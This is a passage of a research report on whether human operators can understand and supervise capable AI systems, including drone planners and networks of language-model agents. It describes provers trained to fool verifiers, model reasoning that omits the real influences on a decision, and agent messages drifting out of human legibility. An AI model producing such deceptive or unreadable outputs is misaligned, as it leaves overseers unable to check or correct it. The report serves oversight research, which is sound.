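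Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have and tried to teach them. AlphaZero chooses a move partly by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared continuations it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a vector v that satisfied

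v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal activations in the preferred and rejected lines. Such a vector measures something that the preferred plan has more of. They chose the vector with the smallest total of absolute entries, which tends to set most entries to zero and so leaves out irrelevant information.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. To select useful concepts, Schut and colleagues tested each one on an earlier version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if the earlier version chose different moves from the final version in most of the example positions, then improved on new examples after training. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A comparison with human games removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

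Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, without any verbal explanation, before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
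| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates a concept the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first put it two squares further on, which provoked Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. Each step makes sense once someone has pointed it out. The grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

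The correct answer was always AlphaZero's move, so the scores also measure how well the grandmasters could predict a stronger player. Their predictions improved, but they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves in positions that Schut and colleagues had selected for being unlike human play.

The evidence that the grandmasters learned specific concepts is fairly weak. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. The study also tested only concepts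 that another program could learn, so it reveals little about those the researchers discarded.

Still, people can apparently learn at least some of the ideas behind a superior system's decisions, and teaching such ideas to grandmasters did not make AlphaZero any weaker. The grandmasters at first failed to predict moves that used those ideas, but this was not an inherent limit. It is unclear whether an ordinary operator could learn as much in a normal training course.

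The method may also help operators whose understanding of a system is out of date. Schut and colleagues looked for interesting positions by finding ones where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. A drone company could compare its old and new planners in the same way and show pilots the situations in which the two act differently. Unlike release notes, this would not depend on engineers knowing what the retraining had changed.

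### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Most operators will get a short explanation on a screen instead of hours of study. One test of such an explanation is whether it helps them predict what the system will do. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) ran this test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, using models that classified text and tabular data. People predicted the models' outputs with and without explanations produced by five methods, and the explanations clearly helped in very few cases. One method, which shows how much each feature counted towards the output, helped people with tabular data but not clearly with text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

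Language models can explain their answers fluently, but the explanations may mislead people about the model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it correctly answers that they can't, its explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction, even though both answers are right. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from models such as GPT-4 were often poor guides to the models' other answers, and that plausible explanations were no better as guides than implausible ones.

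Greater capability can make people's expectations less accurate in the cases that matter. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people's expectations of a model changed after they saw it answer a question. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. Someone who sees a model solve a hard problem may expect it to solve an easier one, as a person would, but models don't always fail on the same questions as people. The study tested whether people could predict if a model would answer correctly, not what its exact answer would be, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. It is still more direct evidence on capability than the automation experiments, which mostly changed how work was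 divided between people and machines.

### What legibility costs

A system could also produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, made an early measurement of the trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking. They trained a language model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it wrote longer solutions that covered several ways of solving each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

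Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, the "prover", against a much smaller model, the "verifier", which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Sometimes the prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and sometimes incorrect ones that would fool it. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and people also found the prover's honest solutions easier to judge. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct, but the prover was less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026) put it at 20 percentage points (60 per cent accuracy against 80) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

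Training became unstable when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, with about one ten-thousandth of its computing power. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a verifier can be inherently too weak to check a solution, however the prover writes it, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" was trained only to get the right answer. A "translator" rewrote its solution in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer. The training penalised the translator for making the solver's wrong answers convincing. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time. A single model trained with roughly the same method as Kirchner and colleagues used was right 22.3 per cent of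 the time.

If these results hold for people and for stronger models, the tax was a design failure, because a different architecture removed it. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they used small models that were already old. They also suggest that the single model may have scored low because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

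The translator only has to keep the solver's answer, not its reasoning, so the translator's solution may be a sound argument for the answer without showing why the solver gave it. This is why Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explanation. A pilot could use a legible argument to confirm that a route avoids every no-fly zone and still not know why the planner chose it, or which route it will choose tomorrow. That may be enough to approve routes, but she needs more to diagnose a fault.

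Stronger models also don't automatically produce reasoning that others can follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) examined 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models on problems in mathematics, science and law-school admissions tests. The researchers gave weaker models increasingly long opening portions of the reasoning and measured how often they reached the right answer. Reasoning from leading open models did relatively poorly on this test. Weaker models are only a stand-in for people, though Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check.

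### Endsley's ironies and practised judgment

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* updates Bainbridge's argument with five ironies. The first is that AI is still not very intelligent. The other four are about what becomes harder for people as AI improves. People are less able to understand AI as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive, and its limits and biases are harder to see as its intelligence grows. They are worse at compensating for its shortcomings as it becomes more capable, and less able to judge how far to trust it as it communicates more naturally.

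The irony about compensating for shortcomings depends on whether people know when they are poorly informed. Endsley argues that an autopilot can improve drivers' awareness when it gives them more time to look around, and reduce it when their attention wanders. Drivers can't easily tell which is happening, so they don't know when to pay closer attention. The irony about limits and biases is similar. People who see an AI's recommendation tend to start from it and look for evidence that supports it, so they are poorly placed to correct its mistakes.

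Endsley's claim that AI is not very intelligent drew on the chatbots of 2023 and has dated. Her other ironies refer to growing intelligence or capability, but most of the causes she gives are opacity, continual change and misplaced trust. Much of her evidence comes from studies of conventional automation, not from comparisons of weaker and stronger AI systems. The ironies are plausible predictions about capable systems, but they don't show how much of operators' difficulty comes from capability itself.

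Wood and Rebera are more hopeful. They argue that someone with good judgment and enough experience can use a system responsibly without seeing how it works. They compare this person to a skilled animal handler, who can tell from subtle cues what an animal is doing and is likely to do next. An operator could get to know an AI system in the same way, learning what it does well and how it behaves near its limits.

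A handler who can do this comprehends the animal in the sense used here, since she can say what it is doing, give a rough reason and predict its behaviour. She doesn't need to know how its brain works. Wood and Rebera's argument is therefore a useful correction to the idea that operators need to understand a network's internal workings. But the argument is philosophical, with military examples, and it doesn't measure how accurately practised operators predict opaque systems.

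Wood and Rebera also attach strict conditions. By default, they would not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves results or lets people do the same work with less. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander who expects to run out of it may hand some tasks to an opaque system, but she must first know roughly how the system works and what mistakes it might make. She must also recognise her own limits, which is difficult if Endsley is right that people are poor judges of their own awareness.

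Frequent updates also make it harder for operators to learn from experience. A dog handler may work with the same dog for years, and its responses change slowly enough for her to keep up. If a company retrains its planner every week, its pilots have only a few days to learn how each new version behaves, and they will see only its routine behaviour unless something unusual happens in that time.

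## Explaining what networks of language-model agents did

Networked AI agents built on language models write to one another in ordinary English, and the software around them can save every message. An operator who wants to know why the agents did something can read what they wrote, whereas a learned drone planner produces routes but no account of how it chose them. But even strong language models that read the record of a failed task often can't find the step where it went wrong.

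### One wrong result, three agents

A language model produces text in response to text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool such as a web search, and the model reads the result and plans again. In a typical network, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among other agents, which use their tools, exchange messages and save results in a shared memory. The orchestrator then assembles an answer or assigns more work.

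Suppose a drone company asks such a network whether a new battery can power an eight-kilometre round trip with a quarter of its charge left. The orchestrator assigns one agent to find the battery's range, a second to do the calculation and a third to check the work.

The first agent finds the maker's test report and saves "Range: 12 km (manufacturer's test)" in the shared memory. The maker ran that test at 20°C, but the note omits the temperature because the orchestrator did not request it. The second agent keeps a quarter of the 12 kilometres in reserve, leaving nine, and reports that the trip is safe. The third confirms that the report gives 12 kilometres and that the arithmetic is right, and approves the answer. On a freezing morning the drones can fly only nine kilometres on a full charge, and they land with a ninth of it left.

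Every message in this example is accurate, and each agent did what the orchestrator asked. But the first agent's note omitted the temperature given in the report, and no later step required anyone to look for it.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case much like this one, in which agents working in sequence estimated a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case, the agents criticised one another's estimates, and the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. Failures like these may go unnoticed because, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal, such as a crash.

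### Why reading the messages is not enough

The first obstacle is the amount of text. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs of Magentic-One, a network in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialist agents. Each run called a language model 29 times on average. If each call produced 300 words, an average run would produce 8,700 words, which would take about 36 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A company with 100 such runs a day would have to spend about 60 hours a day reading them.

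The messages also don't show what input each agent had when it wrote them. The second agent's calculation looks careless if it had seen the maker's full report but sensible if it had seen only the note, so an operator needs the agent's input as well as its output to judge it. However, each input may repeat everything the other agents have written so far. Over 29 steps of 300 words each, this would add about 120,000 words, nearly all of them repeats.

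Even a complete transcript may not contain the real reason for a decision. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer. The third agent might write that it approved the trip because the figures matched, when it would have approved almost anything with a source attached. An operator couldn't learn this from the transcript, but she could test for it by giving the agent a false figure with a source.

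Words can also change meaning as agents reuse them. Suppose one agent marks a route "cleared" after checking for other aircraft, and another later reads "cleared" as permission to fly. A person reading the memory would probably make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues warn that agents' communication could drift until people can't read it, and they want companies to guard against this and other failures. They don't estimate how often it happens.

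### Finding the step that failed

Failure attribution is the search for the cause of a failed run. Researchers usually ask a language model to read the record and name the agent at fault and the step where that agent went wrong. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes, an agent may act several times in a run, so a model can name the wrong step and still pick the right agent.

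Two resources from 2025 established the field. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, sorts failures into 14 kinds, which fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of the work. The battery error could go in the first group or the third. Human annotators agreed closely, with a reported kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the larger collection that followed, of 1,642 records from seven software frameworks, which a language model labelled. MAST helps an engineer identify the kind of failure, but the engineer still has to find where it began.

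The other resource, Who&When, is a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Chen and colleagues report that language models reading these runs in one go had earlier named the right agent 51 to 54 per cent of the time and the right step 12.5 to 13.5 per cent of the time. The result for steps is hardly better than guessing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CatchBench* that random choice finds the right step about 12 per cent of the time on 126 of the runs.

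The failures were hard to explain partly because the records contained what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 per cent of the runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from these records. They therefore collected 220 new failures with full records, including every input, the agents' instructions and the design of the system. A language model then searched these records for the causes of the failures, with different parts of the records removed.

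| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, with the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

In their summary, Chen and colleagues describe the gain from full records as "up to 76%", which is the relative increase from 17 to 30 per cent. With full records, the model found the right step in about 13 more failures out of every 100 but still missed it in 70. Rerunning steps to test a suspicion raised the number of correct answers from about 67 to 73 of the 220, which is too small a difference to be sure of. In these tests, the model was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, which operators often lack, accuracy with full records fell from 30 to 26 per cent.

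Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The model found 52 per cent of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until a later step fails, which then looks like the cause.

Even the experts who labelled these failures, working from complete records, didn't always agree on the right answer. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale similar to kappa. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, given each agent's duties. In the battery example, the third agent is at fault if its job was to check the evidence, because it could still have caught the omission. If its job was only to check the arithmetic, an earlier agent is at fault. *Rethinking Failure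 Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that a failure may have several defensible causes and scores a model on how well it ranks the steps, with partial credit for steps that only some annotators would blame.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a single step is always at fault. It classifies communication failures and allows a failed run to have several labels, because several causes can interact. The study deliberately included only runs that ended in a wrong answer. Successful runs may contain many of the same problems, which another agent corrected or which happened to do no harm.

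### Whether stronger models close the gap

Zhao and colleagues tested newer models on the 126 shorter, automatically generated runs in Who&When. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45 per cent of them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately and several times each, scored between 45 and 50 per cent. Stronger models have therefore greatly improved results since 2025, when the models available then did little better than chance. But the two later releases were at best slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, and all three models still missed about half the decisive steps.

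The test may understate what these models can do. Who&When lacks the agents' inputs, and Zhao and colleagues cut each step to 1,500 characters. Chen and colleagues supplied full records but used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither study gave the best models full records, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to missing information.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* found that failure attribution did not steadily improve as models grew larger. It also found that the failing step was easier to detect from a model's internal state than from its answers, so models may hold useful information that ordinary questions don't bring out. Special training can help. The small model described in *AgenTracer*, which its developers trained on failures they had planted or confirmed by rerunning, beat much larger general models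 on Who&When by up to 18 per cent.

Broader questions about failures are easier to answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* seems to have asked whether the agent or a defective task was to blame, which is much less specific than asking which of 29 steps went wrong. A model that could run code and tests in a working copy of the software agreed with human judgements at a kappa of 0.833, close to the 0.929 between people.

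An operator would rather be warned while a run is still going, and Zhao and colleagues also tested whether this was possible. They scored each method by how often it rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On software repair tasks, a simple measure of a run's size scored 0.79 after a quarter of the run, because failed runs tended to be shorter. This is little use in practice, since nobody knows when a quarter of the run has passed until the run is over. On a second set of 660 runs, in which agents used tools and dealt with users, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete record.

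All these scores come from testing better investigators on a fixed set of old failures. The agents that an operator supervises are improving too, and *Who&When Pro* asserts that their failures grow subtler as they become more capable. If so, a stronger investigator may leave the operator no better off. Testing that claim would require comparing failures from weaker and stronger agents on the same tasks. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures with known causes, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. But planted errors can be unrealistically easy to spot. When Zhao and colleagues planted errors themselves, a simple check for traces of the editing found every one, and they refused to treat the results as evidence.

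A more basic gap is that none of the experiments tests whether reading a model's answer helps operators better understand the network they supervise. The experiments score the answer against a human label.

### What thirteen builders wanted to see

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company about what would make networks of language-model agents transparent. Eight had technical jobs and five had other jobs, such as product management. Each had built a multi-agent tool that people were using for everyday work.

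The interviewees meant different things by transparency. Some wanted to see inside the network so that they could find bugs, and one wanted to know at every moment what information each agent had when it made a decision. For another, transparency meant telling users what the tool could not do. Others asked for a picture of how the agents worked together, perhaps as a group chat or a flow diagram, or for an audit log that would let them reconstruct an event. One gave priority to publishing the code openly so that outsiders could reproduce the results.

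Developers and users had conflicting needs. A developer looking for a bug needs every message and input, but interviewees thought a summary of what the system does and how well it works would serve users better. Naik and colleagues conclude that the detail developers need could overwhelm or confuse users, and that a version simplified for users could hide what an auditor needs. In the battery example, the operator needs to know only that the range assumes 20°C. A summary could tell her that in one line, but the person or system writing it might leave out the temperature, as the first agent did.

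The researchers inferred this conflict from the interviews and did not measure how either group performed with more or less detail. Everyone who described users' needs was also a builder, so people who only operate such a network might want something else.

The "catch-22" of the title came from an interviewee who thought that businesses needed transparency to rely on these systems, but that new customers first wanted proof that the systems worked. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. A company that waits until its first serious failure may not have saved the inputs needed to explain it.

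### Military command and agents from several companies

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational data and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing tests could support such promises.

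Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which they think agents weaken. For example, testers assume that the system they examined is the one that soldiers will use. But an agent with a memory changes as it works, and new agents may join a network after testers have approved it. Their evidence is about testing methods, and they support their claims about operators largely by argument. They write that opacity, adaptation and delegation erode the operator's mental model, leave less time to intervene and increase the work of supervision. They did not assess whether people can supervise these systems because, they say, that requires experiments with human subjects.

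Much of the supervision would consist of approving what agents propose, and reviewers can lack time as well as understanding. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a proposal properly. If the agents send 60 an hour, she has one minute for each. When Waymo's staff fell behind in San Francisco, people could see the cars standing in the street. But an officer who falls behind can approve proposals without reading them, and her record will show prompt decisions and no backlog. Mirsky and colleagues add that referring a decision to a person achieves nothing if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

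Researchers have proposed several remedies for overload. Richard and colleagues want testers to promise less, for example only that a system is fit for one kind of mission within set limits, and to put an expiry date on test results. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that software for supervising agents should allocate people's limited attention as well as pass on their commands. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither work reports a trial in which they improved operators' understanding.

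Supervision is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can inspect or stop them all. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and each controls only its own agents. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Failures may then appear only across a population of agents, where no single organisation can control them.

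Suppose 40 companies have purchasing agents that switch suppliers when delivery takes more than five days. One supplier falls behind, and all 40 agents move their orders to the same rival. That supplier soon falls behind too, and the agents move the orders back. Each company's log contains two sensible decisions and the reasons for them. No one could tell from a single company's log that the agents are causing the delays they are trying to avoid, but someone with all 40 logs could see it by graphing orders over time.

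Reid and colleagues offer a framework for deciding who could act on such risks, but they don't measure how common the risks are. *The Ineliminable Anchor* likewise argues that checking every component can't replace checking the whole, and proposes that feedback about wider consequences should reach someone who can respond. It isn't obvious who that would be among competing companies.

### What complete records would leave unsolved

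Better records and tools would remove some of these difficulties. With saved inputs and system descriptions, a model found 30 per cent of the decisive steps, up from 17 per cent, without any change to the agents. When an operator can't explain a failure because nobody saved what the agents had read, the system's design is at fault. The same is true if the battery network has nowhere to record test conditions. A required field for temperature would have been easy to add, and it would have passed the missing fact from the first agent to the third.

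Saving more text would also give operators more to read, and it would not reveal an influence that the model never wrote down. Examining the model's internal state or rerunning a step with one fact changed might reveal it, but reruns have brought only a small gain so far, which is a reason for caution. Even experts who could see every input disagreed about where some runs went wrong, though this matters less for comprehension than one would expect from the low scores. An operator who knows that the temperature went missing from the record understands the battery failure, even if she and her colleagues disagree about which agent to blame.

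Even if all 40 of the purchasing agents' logs were complete, each company would have only its own. Pooling the logs would reveal the pattern, but it would also show each company its competitors' orders.

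## Tests that would separate an inherent limit from a design failure

Missing records are an obvious design flaw, but most losses of comprehension are harder to classify. An operator who can't follow a capable fleet looks the same whether the cause is a poor display or a limit that no display could overcome. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the design and measure how her understanding changes.

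If poor design causes the operator's loss of understanding, some redesign will remove that loss without making deliveries worse. If the loss is inherent, part of it will remain even when she has the best display anyone can build, complete records and as much time as she wants. If there is a trade-off between understanding and performance, she will understand more only as the fleet performs worse.

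Time has to be on that list because, under a short deadline, a reader who needs more time gets the same score as one who could never understand the answer. Kirchner and colleagues, who gave people 45 seconds to judge each of a model's solutions, acknowledge that this is only one of many ways to measure legibility. Some of the solutions that people couldn't follow in 45 seconds might have made sense to them in ten minutes. A trade-off can also exist only because of the designs tried so far. The "legibility tax" seemed an unavoidable result of making answers readable until Kim and Lee divided the work between two models.

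### Splitting an operator's error into three parts

Suppose a simulation of the drone fleet pauses every few minutes, and at each pause the operator states the probability that drone seven will leave its filed route in the next two minutes. The outcome is scored 1 if the drone leaves and 0 if it stays, and her error is the squared difference between her probability and that score. If she says 70 per cent and the drone leaves, her error is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

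The decomposition below is this report's own, but it builds on older ones. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) separated, among other things, how predictable the environment is from how faithfully an information system represents it. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues used a simpler division to explain why hundreds of researchers with 12,942 facts about each child had predicted school grades six years later so badly. Part of the error was irreducible, because children with identical recorded facts went on to get different grades. The rest was learning error, the predictor's failure to find the average grade among children with the same recorded facts. The division applies to both human and machine predictors.

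An operator needs a third part because she sees the system only through a display. Let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0. Let s be the forecast of the best available predictor with the full state of the system, d the forecast of the best available predictor that sees only the operator's display, and q the operator's own forecast. With E for the average over many trials,

E(q − Y)² = E(s − Y)² + [E(d − Y)² − E(s − Y)²] + [E(q − Y)² − E(d − Y)²].

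The equation holds because the added terms cancel. It is useful because each part has a different remedy. The first part is the error that remains even with all the recorded information. The second is the error caused by what the display leaves out. The third is the operator's own error, caused by a wrong mental model, inattention or lack of time.

In an invented example, drone seven leaves its route in 20 per cent of trials with either planner, so anyone who always answered "20 per cent" would have an average error of 0.16.

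| Average error | Old planner, old display | Better planner, old display | Better planner, new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left with the full system state | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Added by the display | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Added by the operator | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Operator's total | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The better planner raises the operator's error from 0.08 to 0.13, and the new display brings it back to 0.08, so the increase was a design failure. But the value in the first row has doubled, so the best score any operator could reach may have become worse, and someone who compared only the totals would miss this.

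We can say only that it "may" have become worse, because the first row gives only an upper bound on the inherent part. That bound is 0.04, because a display could show the full-state predictor's forecast and the operator could copy it. The inherent part could well be smaller, because a better predictor or new data might reduce the error further. For example, drone seven's turns might look random until an engineer adds the wind speed at roof height to the data. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that error is "irreducible" only relative to a given set of information, and that nobody can know when all the reducible error has gone.

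The bound also applies only to the stated task. Yan and Rahal note that a person's vote is easier to predict at the next election than three elections ahead, and drone seven's route is likewise easier to predict two minutes ahead than twenty. Operators' ability to explain the system's behavior needs a separate test, such as having them diagnose planted faults.

To estimate the second and third parts, researchers need a predictor that has the same information as the operator. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) describes one for small problems, a lookup table that gives the best prediction for each combination of known facts. The study used these tables to measure how much of the achievable improvement in prediction theories of human behaviour captured. A leading theory of choice under risk was 95 per cent complete despite a large error, so a better theory using the same facts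 could have reduced that error only slightly. The best model of how people perceive randomness was only 24 per cent complete.

The same calculation works for an operator. With the better planner and the old display, she improves on the constant answer by 0.16 − 0.13 = 0.03, while the display allows an improvement of 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. She achieves 43 per cent of the possible improvement, so training might help her. With the new display she achieves 73 per cent. A real fleet's display has too many combinations for a lookup table, so researchers would have to train a model instead. A poor model would make the display look less informative than it is and the operator look better at using it. The third part can be negative if she knows something that isn't on the display, such as news of a street fair from a colleague.

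### An experiment that varies three things separately

The decomposition shows where a loss occurs but not why. To find out why, researchers could run an experiment with two versions of each suspected cause, in every combination.

To vary capability, half the sessions would use a good route planner and half a much better one. Both would act without asking the operator, so the degree of automation would stay the same. To vary interaction, each drone would have about two neighbours close enough to affect its route in half the sessions and about six in the rest. Flying closer together might delay deliveries, so the researchers would have to adjust distances and deadlines until both arrangements delivered the same share of parcels on time. The interface would be either today's display or the best one designers could build. The better display would include full records but no printed forecast,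 because operators could simply read the answers from it.

This gives eight combinations. Working fleet pilots would go through all eight in different orders. They would predict what drones will do and diagnose planted faults, first with a time limit and then without one. Students would be cheaper, but the dispute over nuclear simulators began partly because losses found among students did not reappear among professionals.

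| Effect | What the researchers would see | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | The better planner lowers scores equally with both displays | A loss that this redesign does not reach, and that may be inherent |
| Interaction alone | Six neighbours lower scores equally with both planners | Dependence between drones does the harm, not capability |
| Interface alone | The best display raises all scores equally | The display helps, but does not explain a loss from capability |
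| Capability and interface | The better planner lowers scores only with today's display | A design failure |
| Capability and interaction | The better planner lowers scores only with six neighbours | Capability does harm through the drones' effects on one another |
| Interaction and interface | Six neighbours lower scores only with today's display | A design failure in showing how drones affect one another |
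| All three | The better planner lowers scores only with six neighbours and today's display | A design failure, even in the case most likely to be inherent |

The eight combinations can't reveal a trade-off, because changing the display doesn't change how well the drones deliver. The researchers would need additional planners, such as one restricted to routes that can be justified in a single line. They could plot comprehension against punctuality for each planner. If deliveries were later with every planner that pilots understood better, that would be evidence of a trade-off, though only among the planners tested.

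Several other differences could be mistaken for an effect of capability. If the better planner also failed less often, pilots might stop watching it, which is Endsley's conundrum again, so both planners should fail equally often and in the same ways. The number of drones and requests should also match, and if the better planner still leaves pilots with less to do, a fixed side task can equalize the workload. Pilots should train on each planner to a set standard, not for a set number of hours, because an unfamiliar planner may take longer to learn. If a gap in understanding closes after 20 more hours of training, it was a design failure under the definition used here.

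A statistical interaction, such as a loss that shrinks with a better display, usually takes more people to detect than a simple difference. If the better planner lowers pilots' scores by 10 points with today's display and 5 with the best one, the average loss is 7.5 points and the display changes that loss by 5. The estimate of the display's effect is also noisier, because it is a difference between two differences. If chance variation is similar and independent in all eight combinations, detecting the display's effect takes nine times as many pilots as detecting the average loss, or 270 instead of 30. If the best display removed the whole loss, both effects would take the same number of pilots to detect. An experiment with 30 pilots could therefore detect the effect of a display that removes the whole loss but miss the effect of one that removes only part of it.

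A study can miss a gap that exists, so researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap would be harmless and check whether their data rule out anything larger. They should also avoid easy questions, because if everyone scores 98 out of 100 with the best display, the display will seem to have removed a loss in understanding that harder questions would have exposed.

Groups of language-model agents are also difficult to compare because they can behave differently each time they get the same task. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs. Before testing any operators, researchers would have to repeat each scenario many times to establish that one network is more capable than another.

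### Evidence from incidents

Experiments use faults that someone has already thought of, so they can't replace the study of real failures. For a real failure, an investigator can ask whether a team with full logs could reconstruct the cause, whether anyone could have foreseen the failure from the design documents, and whether the fix made the system less capable.

If a competent team with complete logs can't find the cause, that is some evidence of an inherent limit, though a better team or better tools might still succeed. If the danger was clear from the design documents and the fix had no drawbacks, it was a design failure. If the only effective fix slows the system down, the owner faces a trade-off. Engineers gave explanations for both the Amazon and air traffic outages, and fixes with few drawbacks seem possible. It is harder to judge whether anyone could have foreseen either failure,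 because everyone who reads the documents now knows what happened.

Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing the outcome in an experiment first published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group judged from the passage alone. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as true, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

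Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reporting an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

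This tendency is called hindsight bias, and asking people to set aside what they know doesn't remove it. When Fischhoff asked a second group of students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. An engineer who reads about one site flooding a national network may believe the danger was obvious from the plans.

A fair test of foresight would use analysts who don't know the outcome. They would receive the design documents of a system that later failed, as they stood before the incident, mixed with documents from similar systems that ran without trouble. They would then list the most likely failures and give a probability for each. The scoring would have to penalize false alarms, because an analyst who lists 500 dangers will probably include the right one. Analysts might recognize famous outages, so companies would need to supply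 failures that never became public.

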